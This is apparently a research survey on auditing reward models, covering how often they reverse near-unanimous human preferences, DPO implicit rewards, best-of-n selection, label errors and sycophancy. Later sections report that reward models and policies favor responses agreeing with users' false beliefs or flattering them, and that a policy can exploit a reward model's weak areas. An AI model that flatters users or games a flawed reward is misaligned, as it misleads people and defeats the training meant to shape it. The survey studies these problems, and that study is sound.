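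A response's implicit reward rises only when the policy becomes more likely to write its exact tokens, and this can make paraphrases of the response less likely. The experiment used just eight handwritten responses, so it is an extreme case. When Razin and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward models were generally less accurate than ordinary ones on paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better on math and code. An auditor who uses the third test should therefore include several paraphrases of each response. A reversal that disappears under paraphrase is probably weak evidence of what the policy has learned about the content.

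A policy can also rank responses well without being able to write good ones. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked the valid route above the invalid one in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model generated no valid routes.

Raw likelihoods are also an unreliable guide to the quality of a policy's writing. During DPO training, Chen and colleagues compared likelihood accuracy with how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's own responses to a baseline. Both rose at first, but as the policy moved further from the reference model, likelihood accuracy kept rising while the responses got worse.

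*AMaPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, still uses likelihood accuracy as its main measure during training, citing its predictive value within a certain distance of the reference model. It also treats ranking responses by raw probability as equivalent to ranking them by training score for most DPO-style methods. This equivalence fails for DPO itself because its score subtracts the reference model's log-probability, as the example with summaries A and B shows.

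### How optimization magnifies a reversal

If a developer does train a policy on a reward model's scores, the usual penalty for drifting is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for B by the formula for A removes $Z(x)$:

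$$\frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi^*(A \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}\; e^{(r(B) - r(A))/\beta}$$

For a reversed margin of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the last factor is $e^5$, or about 148, as in the first section. Whether this makes the trained policy favor B depends on the reference model. If the reference model was 1,000 times as likely to write A as B, the trained policy still favors A by about 7 to 1, but if it was only 10 times as likely, the trained policy favors B by about 15 to 1. With a stronger penalty, such as a $\beta$ of 0.5, the factor would be only about 2.7.

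A reversal may have no visible effect if the policy never writes either response. Suppose the reference model writes B once in a billion responses, and B scores 0.5 above everything else the policy writes. Ideal training raises B's probability to about one in seven million, so users still won't see it. But the effect grows exponentially with the margin. If B scored 2 points above everything else, the ideal policy would write it about a third of the time.

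In practice, reinforcement learning would probably miss such a rare response even at the larger margin, because the reward model can only score responses that the policy generates. Faults that the policy already shows occasionally are more dangerous. An auditor can distinguish these cases by estimating how likely the policy is to generate responses like those in a reversed pair, using either log-probabilities or sampling.

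### Selecting the best of many

Best-of-n selection can amplify the effect of a reversal without any training. The policy writes $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in 100 leaves out a safety warning, and the reward model scores these responses highest even though everyone prefers the ones with the warning. If the policy writes only one response, the user has a 1% chance of getting one without the warning. The chance rises to 15% with the best of 16 and 47% with the best of 64.

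An auditor can test a reward model on groups of responses as well as pairs. The benchmark *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes lists on which a model succeeds only if it ranks the winning response above each of at least two losing ones. GPT-4o, used as a judge, picked the more helpful response in 81.5% of pairs but succeeded on only 63.9% of the lists. The list results also correlated better than the pair results did with how well reward models selected responses on other benchmarks. The labels came from GPT-4, which agreed with human annotators on only 75% to 78% of a sample, so many failures may be disagreements with GPT-4 rather than with people. An auditor could build the same kind of test from human votes by collecting one response that a panel unanimously preferred to each of several others.

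Researchers can also train policies to look for reversals. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) used two policies and a group of five preference models, which predict the probability that people prefer one response to another. One policy wrote responses that the five models were likely to agree on, and the other wrote alternatives intended to make them disagree. They used high disagreement as a sign of possible error because measuring it requires no human votes.

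An LLM then judged each pair 11 times in place of human annotators. Formenti and colleagues counted a clear reversal when more than 80% of its verdicts went against the group's average prediction. Of the pairs written by the trained policies, 7.0% were clear reversals that high disagreement had flagged, compared with 2.6% for the untrained policies. But the untrained policies produced more reversals when those of any strength were counted, flagged or not (34.3% against 19.4%). The method therefore made reversals easier to find without making them more common. It would miss any pair on which all five models made the same mistake.

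### Do offline tests predict the trained policy?

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations, provides the most direct evidence on whether a reward model's test results predict the policy it produces. Frick and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored every response. For each prompt, a reward model's highest-scoring response became the chosen one in a training pair, and another of the 16, picked at random by rank, became the rejected one. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, so the nine policies differed only in the reward model used.

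Next they put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question and vote between two anonymous models' answers. Over six days in September 2024, they collected 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three untrained models, and converted the votes to Arena Scores with the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows these scores beside accuracies that Frick, Li and colleagues list in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an online summary of the project. Human-preference accuracy covers only difficult prompts. Correctness accuracy is the average over five benchmarks with checkable answers.

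| Reward model | Human-preference accuracy | Correctness accuracy | Arena Score of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
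| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies scored no higher than the model they started from, although each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy led the original model by 38 points, which means it would win about 55% of votes between the two.

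Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the Arena Score, ahead of correctness accuracy, but it was far from perfect. For example, the OffsetBias model was less accurate than Skywork's Llama model on difficult prompts but produced a policy that scored 24 points higher.

Metrics that compared whole chatbots barely predicted how well a trained policy would perform. Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to rank 20 chatbots and measured how well the ranking matched people's. On difficult prompts, Skywork's Gemma model matched best, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs of responses, and the policy trained with it scored below the original model. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out in a chatbot's average, but the policy learns from each of them during training.

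Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt, such as math or coding, predicted the Arena Score better than its average accuracy did. The correlation for the weakest categories reached 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the Arena Score. But Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and a correlation among high scorers may not hold across the full range of scores, so this result doesn't show that a good RewardBench score is harmful.

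All these correlations are calculated from nine reward models. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the Arena Scores, but with nine models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many metrics and categories, so chance probably inflated the strongest correlations somewhat.

The experiment covered one starting model and one training method. DPO used a fixed set of responses, so training couldn't keep exposing the policies to new reward model errors as reinforcement learning would. Those errors might matter more in reinforcement learning. The benchmark also has only one person's vote on each of its 16,038 preference pairs, which is too few to calculate a reversal rate. The result therefore supports testing reward models on individual pairs but doesn't show whether a lower reversal rate would predict a better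 policy.

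## How often do reward models reverse consensus preferences?

A current reward model probably reverses between 1% and 15% of near-unanimous preferences about ordinary text. That range is a judgment, because each study behind it differs from a proper audit. Some used panels of five, others asked only one person, and the study that counted reversals most directly tested a much simpler model than developers use today. Two studies found that reward models disagreed with people 40% to 50% of the time on pairs that researchers had selected or built to be difficult.

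### A count on panels of five

Nasipuri and colleagues made the most direct count of these reversals for text. They used the Habermas Machine data, in which five people rank four AI-written statements on a group discussion topic. In each trial, they drew 500 topics at random and used the sentence-embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 to convert each statement, together with its question, into 768 numbers. They fitted a linear reward to the five votes on each pair of statements, using the Bradley–Terry loss. For comparison, they fitted two other linear rewards using their own methods.

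| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Minimum-slack program | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Penalized program | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

These rates imply that about a quarter of the pairs, roughly 760 per trial, were unanimous. The Bradley–Terry reward reversed about 17 of those 760.

The 22.71% covers pairs that people decided 4–1 or 3–2, so it doesn't count reversals of a consensus. The Bradley–Terry loss only weakly penalizes a model for scoring the minority's choice higher on such pairs. If a model goes from scoring the majority's choice 0.2 higher to scoring the other response 0.2 higher, the loss per vote rises by 0.20 on a 5–0 pair but only 0.04 on a 3–2 pair.

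### How the linear programs work

The two other methods are linear programs. Each adds a small correction, called slack, to every statement's linear score:

$$r(c) = \theta \cdot x_c + \varepsilon_c$$

Here $x_c$ is the statement's list of features, $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\varepsilon_c$ is the slack. With enough slack, the scores can match any ranking, so the programs can require every unanimous preference, and nearly every majority preference, to hold by a margin of at least 0.00001. They also keep each weight between −1 and 1, because otherwise they could widen the margins by scaling up all the weights.

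Majority preferences sometimes form cycles, which no scores can satisfy. To break the cycles, Nasipuri and colleagues order the statements by how many others beat them in a majority vote, and drop the majority preferences that contradict this order. They prove that this never drops a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers A to B, then A beats B and every statement that B beats, so fewer statements beat A than beat B.

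With the slack included, the scores satisfy every preference the program requires. But a new statement has no slack, so only the linear part of the score is useful for it. The percentages in the table are for the linear part alone.

The minimum-slack program chooses the weights that need the least total slack, but these can be bad weights for the linear part. In one example, four statements have a single feature with the values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the only voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. No weight can reproduce this ranking. A positive weight reverses two of the voter's six preferences and a negative weight reverses four, but the program picks a negative weight because it needs less slack. The penalized program adds a penalty for each pair on which the linear part falls short, and it picks a positive weight in this example.

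This example has only one voter, so every preference is unanimous. The reversals happen because the feature can't express that voter's ranking.

### Fitting and testing on the same votes

Nasipuri and colleagues counted each reward's reversals on the same pairs they used to fit it. An audit's consensus set has to be held out of training, so their count is not a reversal rate in the audit's sense. A reward usually fits its training data better than new data, so the rates on new topics would probably be higher.

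Memorization is a serious concern here. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that, unless the features align in special ways, a linear reward with 768 features can satisfy all the required preferences among any 769 statements, regardless of their content. They used 2,000 statements, which is not far above that limit. Each topic has four statements, and any three margins that link them all determine the rest, so each topic provides only three independent comparisons. The 500 topics therefore provide 1,500 independent comparisons, or about two for each weight.

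Further experiments compressed the 768 features into fewer by keeping the combinations that varied most across statements. The table gives the share of unanimous pairs reversed in some of these experiments.

| Topics | Features | Independent comparisons per weight | Bradley–Terry | Minimum-slack program | Penalized program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 768 | 2 | 2.24% | 0.65% | 0.44% |
| 500 | 500 | 3 | 3.34% | 6.74% | 5.07% |
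| 500 | 250 | 6 | 6.29% | 9.51% | 8.04% |
| 500 | 150 | 10 | 8.34% | 10.90% | 9.26% |
| 100 | 100 | 3 | 5.70% | 7.58% | 5.91% |
| 100 | 25 | 12 | 14.93% | 15.60% | 13.69% |

With 500 features instead of 768, the penalized program's rate rises from 0.44% to 5.07%, so the 0.44% rate depended on having almost enough weights to fit everything. Compression also discards information about the text, which would raise the rates even if memorization stayed the same. For example, with three comparisons per weight, the Bradley–Terry reward reversed 3.3% of unanimous pairs with 500 features and 5.7% with 100.

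The linear programs also lost their advantage on unanimous pairs. The Bradley–Terry reward had the lowest reversal rate in five of the eight experiments with compressed features. A likely reason is that the programs treat a 3–2 majority the same as a 5–0 one, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss depends on the vote counts. When the weights can't satisfy every preference, the programs may violate a unanimous preference to satisfy one held by a narrow majority.

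Nasipuri and colleagues limited the optimization to 100 steps. If it stopped before reaching the best fit, some of the Bradley–Terry reversals may be due to the optimizer rather than the loss.

Most importantly, this reward is linear on fixed embeddings, whereas developers of frontier reward models often train the whole network and start from much larger models than the one that produced these embeddings. A frontier model could distinguish statements whose embeddings from a small model are almost identical. The statements were also written for group deliberation, so the reversal rate might differ for a chatbot's answers about cooking or code.

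### Unanimous votes on images

The rate was much higher for the graphic designs from the first section. When all five professional designers agreed on a pair, Zhu and colleagues' two models reversed their preference 32.3% and 34.7% of the time.

However, these unanimous votes are weak evidence of consensus. If every pair split designers 68 to 32, then 15% of panels would vote 5–0, 38% would vote 4–1 and 47% would vote 3–2. The actual shares were 17%, 36% and 47%. Most of the 5–0 votes could therefore come from pairs on which nearly a third of designers would have disagreed with the panel. A model that ranks such a pair differently from the panel has made a questionable choice, but it hasn't reversed a near-unanimous preference.

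Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, found that agreement also depends on how clearly researchers phrase the question. Their benchmark has 5,211 pairs of responses to prompts that include images. For some categories, three experts judged whether responses were correct, and in early trials they were unanimous 61% of the time. Some experts had flagged minor or unclear points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil in a picture that didn't show which. Yasunaga and colleagues then told the experts to look only for major errors and omissions, and unanimity rose to 75%. When experts compared two responses, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

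Better instructions can therefore make a consensus set larger even if the responses and people's values stay the same. They also change which preferences the set contains. An expert who ignores minor errors may agree with colleagues more often, but a user might still care about those errors. Two audits with different instructions could report different reversal rates for the same model.

The models in the benchmark acted as judges, seeing both responses at once. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right on 72% of all pairs. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. The 72% mixes human votes with answer keys from other datasets. The most relevant category contains 654 pairs in which both responses were correct or both were incorrect, and most of the experts preferred one response. GPT-4o chose the preferred response on 69% of these pairs.

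That accuracy is consistent with a wide range of reversal rates. Suppose the experts disagreed on a quarter of the 654 pairs. GPT-4o's error rate on the undisputed pairs would then be between 8%, if it was wrong on every disputed pair, and 41%, if it was right on every disputed pair. The true share of disputed pairs may not be a quarter, because the benchmark left out pairs on which the experts had no majority preference. GPT-4o also judged each pair in only one order, so some of its errors may be due to response order.

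Other evidence about judges is also indirect. He et al. tested ratings of single items rather than rankings. In Ryu et al.'s sample of grammatical corrections, the LLM judges had agreed on half the pairs and split on the other half, so the error rate in that sample doesn't apply to grammatical corrections in general.

### Strong preferences from one person

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested recent models on strong preferences, but only one person judged each pair of answers. Its 87 participants each compared answers that used personal information about them with answers that didn't. In 291 cases, the participant called one answer "much better".

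| Model | Accuracy on "much better" pairs |
|---|---|
| Always choose the answer without personal information | 55.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, given the personal information | 52.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, given only the question | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2 as a judge | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 as a judge, with written criteria | 59.6% |
| Model trained on other participants' choices | 72.8% |

The Skywork model disagreed with people's strong preferences 41% to 47% of the time, even in its best results across several prompts and formats.

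Inconsistent participants explain only a small part of this. People confirmed 73.9% of their "much better" choices when asked again. If each choice had the same chance of reflecting a stable preference, that chance would be about 85%. Correcting for wrong labels, as described in the section on measurement, lowers Skywork's disagreement only slightly, to between 37% and 46%. The model in the last row of the table also predicted these preferences fairly well from just 12 features, including length, headings and whether the personal information was relevant.

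When Skywork was given the personal information, it chose the answer that used that information 81% of the time, compared with 45% for the participants. Without the information, it tended to choose the other answer. Its accuracy was then 67% on pairs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, where people usually disliked the personalized answer, but only 42% on pairs written by Claude Opus 5, where they usually liked it.

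These results are weak evidence about ordinary chatbot answers, because for each participant the researchers started with 100 pairs and kept the 15 with the largest differences due to personal information. People may also reasonably differ about whether an answer should mention their job or hobbies, so one person's "much better" could easily be a preference that half the population doesn't share.

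### Accuracy on mixed levels of agreement

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on MultiPref against every annotator's label, so their figures cover both unanimous and contested pairs. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model matched 63.8% of these labels, compared with 65.1% for Skywork.

Gooding and Mansoor trained four 13-billion-parameter reward models on 2,000 TL;DR comparisons each. One training set had the highest agreement available, another had the lowest, a third matched the range of agreement in the full dataset, and the fourth was random. On 1,267 randomly chosen test comparisons, the model trained on a range of agreement was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

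On news summaries, the scores from the model trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement had a rank correlation of −0.13 with experts' ratings of coherence, so the model slightly favored less coherent summaries. The other three models had correlations of 0.35 to 0.54. Training on contested pairs can therefore produce a model that ranks text against expert opinion, though these correlations don't measure how many unanimous preferences it would reverse.

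### Pairs built to be difficult

Researchers can build pairs in which the wrong response looks plausible but people can still identify the right one. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* with a benchmark called Contrast Instructions. They searched existing datasets for pairs of prompts with similar wording but different meanings, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. A reward model passes if it scores "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory" as an answer to the question about RAM.

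The researchers trained reward models from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, on the same kinds of data. To estimate human accuracy, three of the researchers judged 100 examples and took a majority vote.

| Task | People | Standard reward models | Improved reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 81% | 50.1% | 53.6% |
| Translation | 89% | 56.4% | 60.4% |
| Paraphrasing tweets | 83% | 60.1% | 62.9% |
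| Summarizing news | 78% | 47.7% | 52.6% |
| Average | 82.8% | 53.6% | 57.3% |

On average, the standard models did little better than guessing. Shen and colleagues made two changes, which together raised accuracy by less than four percentage points. During training, they replaced some words in the responses with synonyms to make the models depend less on exact wording. During testing, they averaged each response's score with the scores of very similar examples from the training data.

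Shen and colleagues also reversed the test by having the model choose which of two prompts a response belonged to. Standard reward models were right 49.4% of the time, compared with 81.7% for people. Reward models don't normally compare prompts during training, so this test is less relevant to preference reversals, but the result suggests that the models made little use of the prompt.

The human scores are too low for these examples to count as a consensus set. Even the majority vote of three people missed the expected answer 17% of the time, and some of the labels are debatable. In one example, a tweet says that EJ Manuel "is the 1st QB gone". The expected paraphrase is "My boy EJ Manuel being the 1st QB picked", and the supposedly wrong one says that he was selected as the first quarterback in the 2013 NFL draft. Many people would accept either. An audit could use the RAM example, but it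 would need new votes to separate clear examples like that one from debatable ones like the tweet.

The test also differs from how reward models are used. During reinforcement learning, a reward model mostly compares responses to the same prompt, and a modern policy seldom answers a completely different question. The policy might still misread a detail, such as mistaking "subtractive" for "additive" in a question about primary colors, which is another of the benchmark's examples.

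### Why accuracy on arena votes is not a reversal rate

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models on human votes from LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. One was LM Arena's private 32-billion-parameter model, trained on more than five million human preferences. The other was a public Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters. *DualEval* excluded ties and measured how often each model picked the winner.

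| Subject | Pairs | Private model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Math | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

A decisive vote means only that one person picked a winner, and the next person might have picked the other response. The error rates implied by these accuracies, 12% to 43%, therefore don't show how often reward models reverse clear preferences.

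The public model's 59.6% accuracy is compatible with very different reversal rates. Suppose a quarter of the everyday pairs are unanimous and the population splits 60 to 40 on the rest. If the model always sides with the majority on the contested pairs, they account for 30 percentage points of its 40.4% error rate. The other 10.4 points must come from the unanimous pairs, so the model reverses 42% of them. If the model instead sides with the minority on about 70% of the contested pairs, they account for all its errors and the reversal rate is zero.

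Higher accuracy narrows the range of possible reversal rates but doesn't determine the rate. On math, where people can often check the answer, the private model failed to pick the voter's preferred response in 15 of 120 pairs. Some of those misses could be reversals of a consensus, some could be pairs on which people would disagree, and in others the voter may have been wrong.

### The range the evidence supports

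The table puts the measurements side by side. Only the first three rows count errors on pairs with a unanimous human panel.

| What people judged | Votes per pair and meaning of agreement | Model | Disagreement with the human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements for group discussion | 5, all preferred the same statement | Linear reward, 768 features | 2.2%, on the pairs used for fitting |
| Statements for group discussion | 5, all preferred the same statement | Linear reward, 25 to 500 features | 3.3% to 14.9%, on the pairs used for fitting |
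| Graphic designs | 5, all preferred the same design | Two small image models | 32.3% and 34.7% |
| Responses to prompts with images | 3, majority preference | GPT-4o as a judge | 31% |
| Chatbot answers in MultiPref | 4, every label counted separately | Two large reward models | 35% and 36% |
| Answers with and without personal information | 1, "much better" | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 41% to 47% |
| Answers to similarly worded prompts | No panel vote; people matched 83% of the labels | Reward models based on LLaMA-7B | 46% |
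| Arena answers | 1, any winner | Two reward models | 12.5% to 42.7% |

For natural pairs, the estimate of 1% to 15% depends mostly on the first two rows. The 2.2% figure is probably too low for a linear reward on new text, because Nasipuri and colleagues tested the reward on the same votes it was fitted to. The 14.9% figure comes from a reward with only 25 features, and a current reward model should represent text much better. The upper limit is less certain than it looks, because even the 25-feature reward was fitted using the votes. The lower limit is also uncertain, since a good reward model might reverse fewer than 1% of truly near-unanimous preferences.

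The choice of annotators could account for much of this range. In *Whose Gold?*, unanimous experts and unanimous crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs, so a model that matched the experts perfectly would appear to reverse 9.2% of the crowdworkers' preferences. Auditors can attribute a measured rate of 5% or 10% to the model only if they used large panels from a clearly specified pool.

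Adversarial pairs don't have a single reversal rate, because the rate depends on how hard the set's builder makes it. Someone who kept only the pairs that a model got wrong would measure a reversal rate of 100%. Searching for difficult pairs can also lower the overall rate, as it did in Formenti and colleagues' experiment. The results on similarly worded prompts and personal information show that reward models can do little better than chance on pairs where people do considerably better. Neither set has the panels needed to show how often reward models err when nearly everyone agrees.

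## What lies behind the reversals an audit finds?

A reversed pair can come from a wrong label, a mistake shared by the whole panel, or a fault in the reward model. Each cause needs a different remedy. Training a model on a mistaken label makes the model worse, and more votes of the same kind won't help a model that can't fit the votes it already has.

### Sorting the reversed pairs

An auditor can narrow down the cause with four tests:

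1. Ask a new panel from the same annotator pool to judge the pair, and count only the new votes.
2. Ask experts whether either response contains a false or dangerous claim, without telling them which response the panel or the model preferred.
3. Edit the responses so that only their length, formatting or wording changes, and score them again.
4. Retrain the reward model on the same data with several other random seeds, and check whether the reversal recurs.

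The new vote comes first because there is nothing to explain if people don't really share the preference.

| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The new panel splits or picks the other response | Wrong label | Remove the pair from the count |
| The new panel agrees with the first, but experts find its choice false | Shared human error | Report the pair separately |
| The order becomes correct when the responses match in length, format or wording | Learned shortcut | Train on pairs that contradict the shortcut |
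| Some retrained models reverse the pair and others don't | Chance | Collect more data or average several models |
| Every retrained model reverses it, but adding similar pairs to the training data fixes it | Missing data coverage | Collect more pairs of that kind |
| Adding similar pairs doesn't fix it | Structural limit of the reward model | Change the features, the loss or the rule |

Suppose a panel unanimously preferred a short answer with the right dose of a medicine, but the reward model gave a higher score to a longer answer with the wrong dose. If the right dose scores higher once the longer answer is cut to the same length, the model probably relied on length. If the wrong dose still scores higher in every edited version and with every retrained model, the training data may contain too few pairs that differ only in a number.

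To tell which of the last two rows of the table applies, the developer needs votes on new pairs of the same kind, most of them for training and the rest for testing. Training on only the reversed pair would prove little, because a large network can memorize one pair.

A pair can also belong in more than one row. For example, if long answers usually won in the training data and few pairs showed a long answer losing, the missing coverage caused the shortcut of favoring long answers.

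### Finding wrong labels

Training datasets are too large for people to judge again in full, so developers need a way to find suspicious labels. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices about which chatbot responses are more helpful or less harmful. They treated a label as suspicious if it conflicted with the labels on similar prompts. For each of the 160,800 training pairs, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts and measured how much each of these neighbors changed a language model's prediction of the label:

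$$e_i = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j}\Big[\log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i)\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt with its two responses, $y_i$ is the recorded choice, and $(x_j, y_j)$ is a neighbor given to the model first as an example. Each pair's score was compared with its neighbors' scores, and the 8,500 most extreme pairs, about 5% of the data, were flagged. A very low score means that the neighbors' labels support the opposite choice. A very high score usually means that the model initially gave the recorded choice such a low probability that almost any example raised it.

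An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each flagged pair with the neighbor that contradicted it most. It found a contradiction in 41% of these comparisons, which yielded 3,873 pairs with apparent label errors. In some, the annotator had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. The judge identified the flagged pair's own label as wrong 32.4% of the time, compared with 14.9% for randomly chosen pairs.

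Song and colleagues also trained a policy with DPO on the uncorrected data and tracked its implicit rewards. Late in training, the recorded choice had the higher implicit reward on 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of pairs with apparent label errors, so the policy reversed 59% of these labels despite training on them. Its average loss on the apparent errors rose to 0.955, above the 0.693 of a model that gives both responses equal implicit rewards.

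The conflict began before it was visible in the loss, which was almost the same on suspicious and clean pairs after 100 training steps. For 56.7% of the suspicious pairs and 37.0% of the clean pairs, the training that followed moved the policy in a direction that would make the recorded choice harder to fit.

A training pair whose loss rises while the others' losses fall is therefore a good candidate for a new vote. Its label may still be correct, because the loss could also rise if the model can't fit a correct label for structural reasons.

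Test sets contain bad labels too. Song and colleagues flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in the HH-RLHF test set, and Gemini confirmed 191 errors. Two other judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, often disagreed with Gemini. At least two of the three judges confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. Three language models disagreed with the human label about 37% of the time on the full test set. They disagreed with it 73% to 83% of the time on the 191 apparent errors, and 87% to 95% of the time on the 38 errors that all three judges confirmed.

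These figures suggest that many apparent reversals on HH-RLHF are label errors, but no one collected new human votes on the pairs. The judges and the tested models may share biases, as the nine judges in Kohli's experiment did.

An older method used only reward models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of the fifth of training pairs with the lowest average margins across ten reward models. Reward models trained on the flipped labels were more accurate on validation data than those trained on the originals. Flipping labels this way may help with noisy training data, but it is circular as an explanation of reversals. If the ten models reverse a preference that everyone shares, the method treats the preference as an error and flips its label to match the models, so the reversal disappears.

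### When the whole panel is wrong

A vote can be wrong even when a second panel confirms it, because both panels may prefer a long, confident or flattering answer that contains a false claim. If the reward model ranks a correct answer higher, its reversal improves on the vote.

HelpSteer2 contains possible examples. Song and colleagues compared the most suspicious of the responses rated highest for helpfulness with similar low-rated responses. Gemini found a contradiction in 18 of 70 comparisons, and the errors included invented citations, wrong dates and ignored formatting instructions. Song and colleagues suggest that the raters may have favored fluent, well-formatted text.

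*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how such preferences enter a reward model. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For a prompt that expresses such a belief, the paper pairs each response that agrees with the user with each response that corrects the user. If a fraction $P$ of people prefer the agreeing response, the pair's log-odds are $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. When the Bradley–Terry model can match people's preferences exactly, agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones if and only if the average log-odds across these pairs are positive.

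Log-odds give near-unanimous preferences extra weight. Suppose a prompt has one correcting response and four agreeing ones, and 70% of people prefer each of the first three agreeing responses to the correction, but only 2% prefer the fourth. On average, 53% of people prefer to agree, but the average log-odds are −0.34 because the near-unanimous rejection of the fourth response outweighs the three moderate preferences. The reward therefore favors the correction on average.

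Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of many responses made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others.

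Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy comes from people's preferences rather than from a failure of reward modeling. If so, following a consensus more closely could make a model less truthful. But they didn't collect human votes on their test responses, so the 30% to 40% figure doesn't show whether the reward models matched people's preferences or departed from them.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected human votes on pairs of answers that differed mainly in how much they flattered the user. People preferred the more flattering answer about half the time, while three LLM judges preferred it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Reward models chose it about as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority of three annotators on 40.6% of pairs. So when a model disagrees with people, it may well favor the more flattering answer.

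This supports the reply that a model shouldn't override a consensus without an independent check. A reward model trained on human votes has no separate evidence of which answer is correct. It may rank a correct answer higher for a bad reason, such as a learned penalty for exclamation marks, and the same penalty may lead it to rank a correct answer lower on the next prompt. A second language model isn't an independent check either, because it may have learned the same biases from similar text. Running the code, reading the cited source or asking a specialist gives better evidence.

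The reply seems right as a rule for audits. The auditor should count every reversal of a confirmed consensus, then report how many of the panel's choices the experts found to be false. The developer shouldn't train the model to follow the false ones. When a pair concerns tone or style, there may be no fact to check, and the consensus is then the only standard.

### Votes that don't express a preference

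A panel can also agree without its members holding any real preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one from the way the question is asked. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded but equivalent request. On pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

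Annotators who rated less consistently tended to judge prompts as less harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether this filtering would produce better reward models.

These are ratings of single items, many on contested subjects. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, which describes most consensus pairs. Random answers would also rarely produce a unanimous panel of ten, but a shared reaction to the question could. Annotators asked "Which answer is more thorough?" may all choose the longer answer, even though they would choose the shorter one for their own use.

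The auditor can test for this in the new vote with little extra work, by wording the question differently for half the panel, varying the order of the responses and showing each person a few pairs twice. These checks would not reveal that people consistently interpret a word such as "helpful" in different ways, so the auditor could also ask for a short written reason with each vote, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

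### Which features does the model reward?

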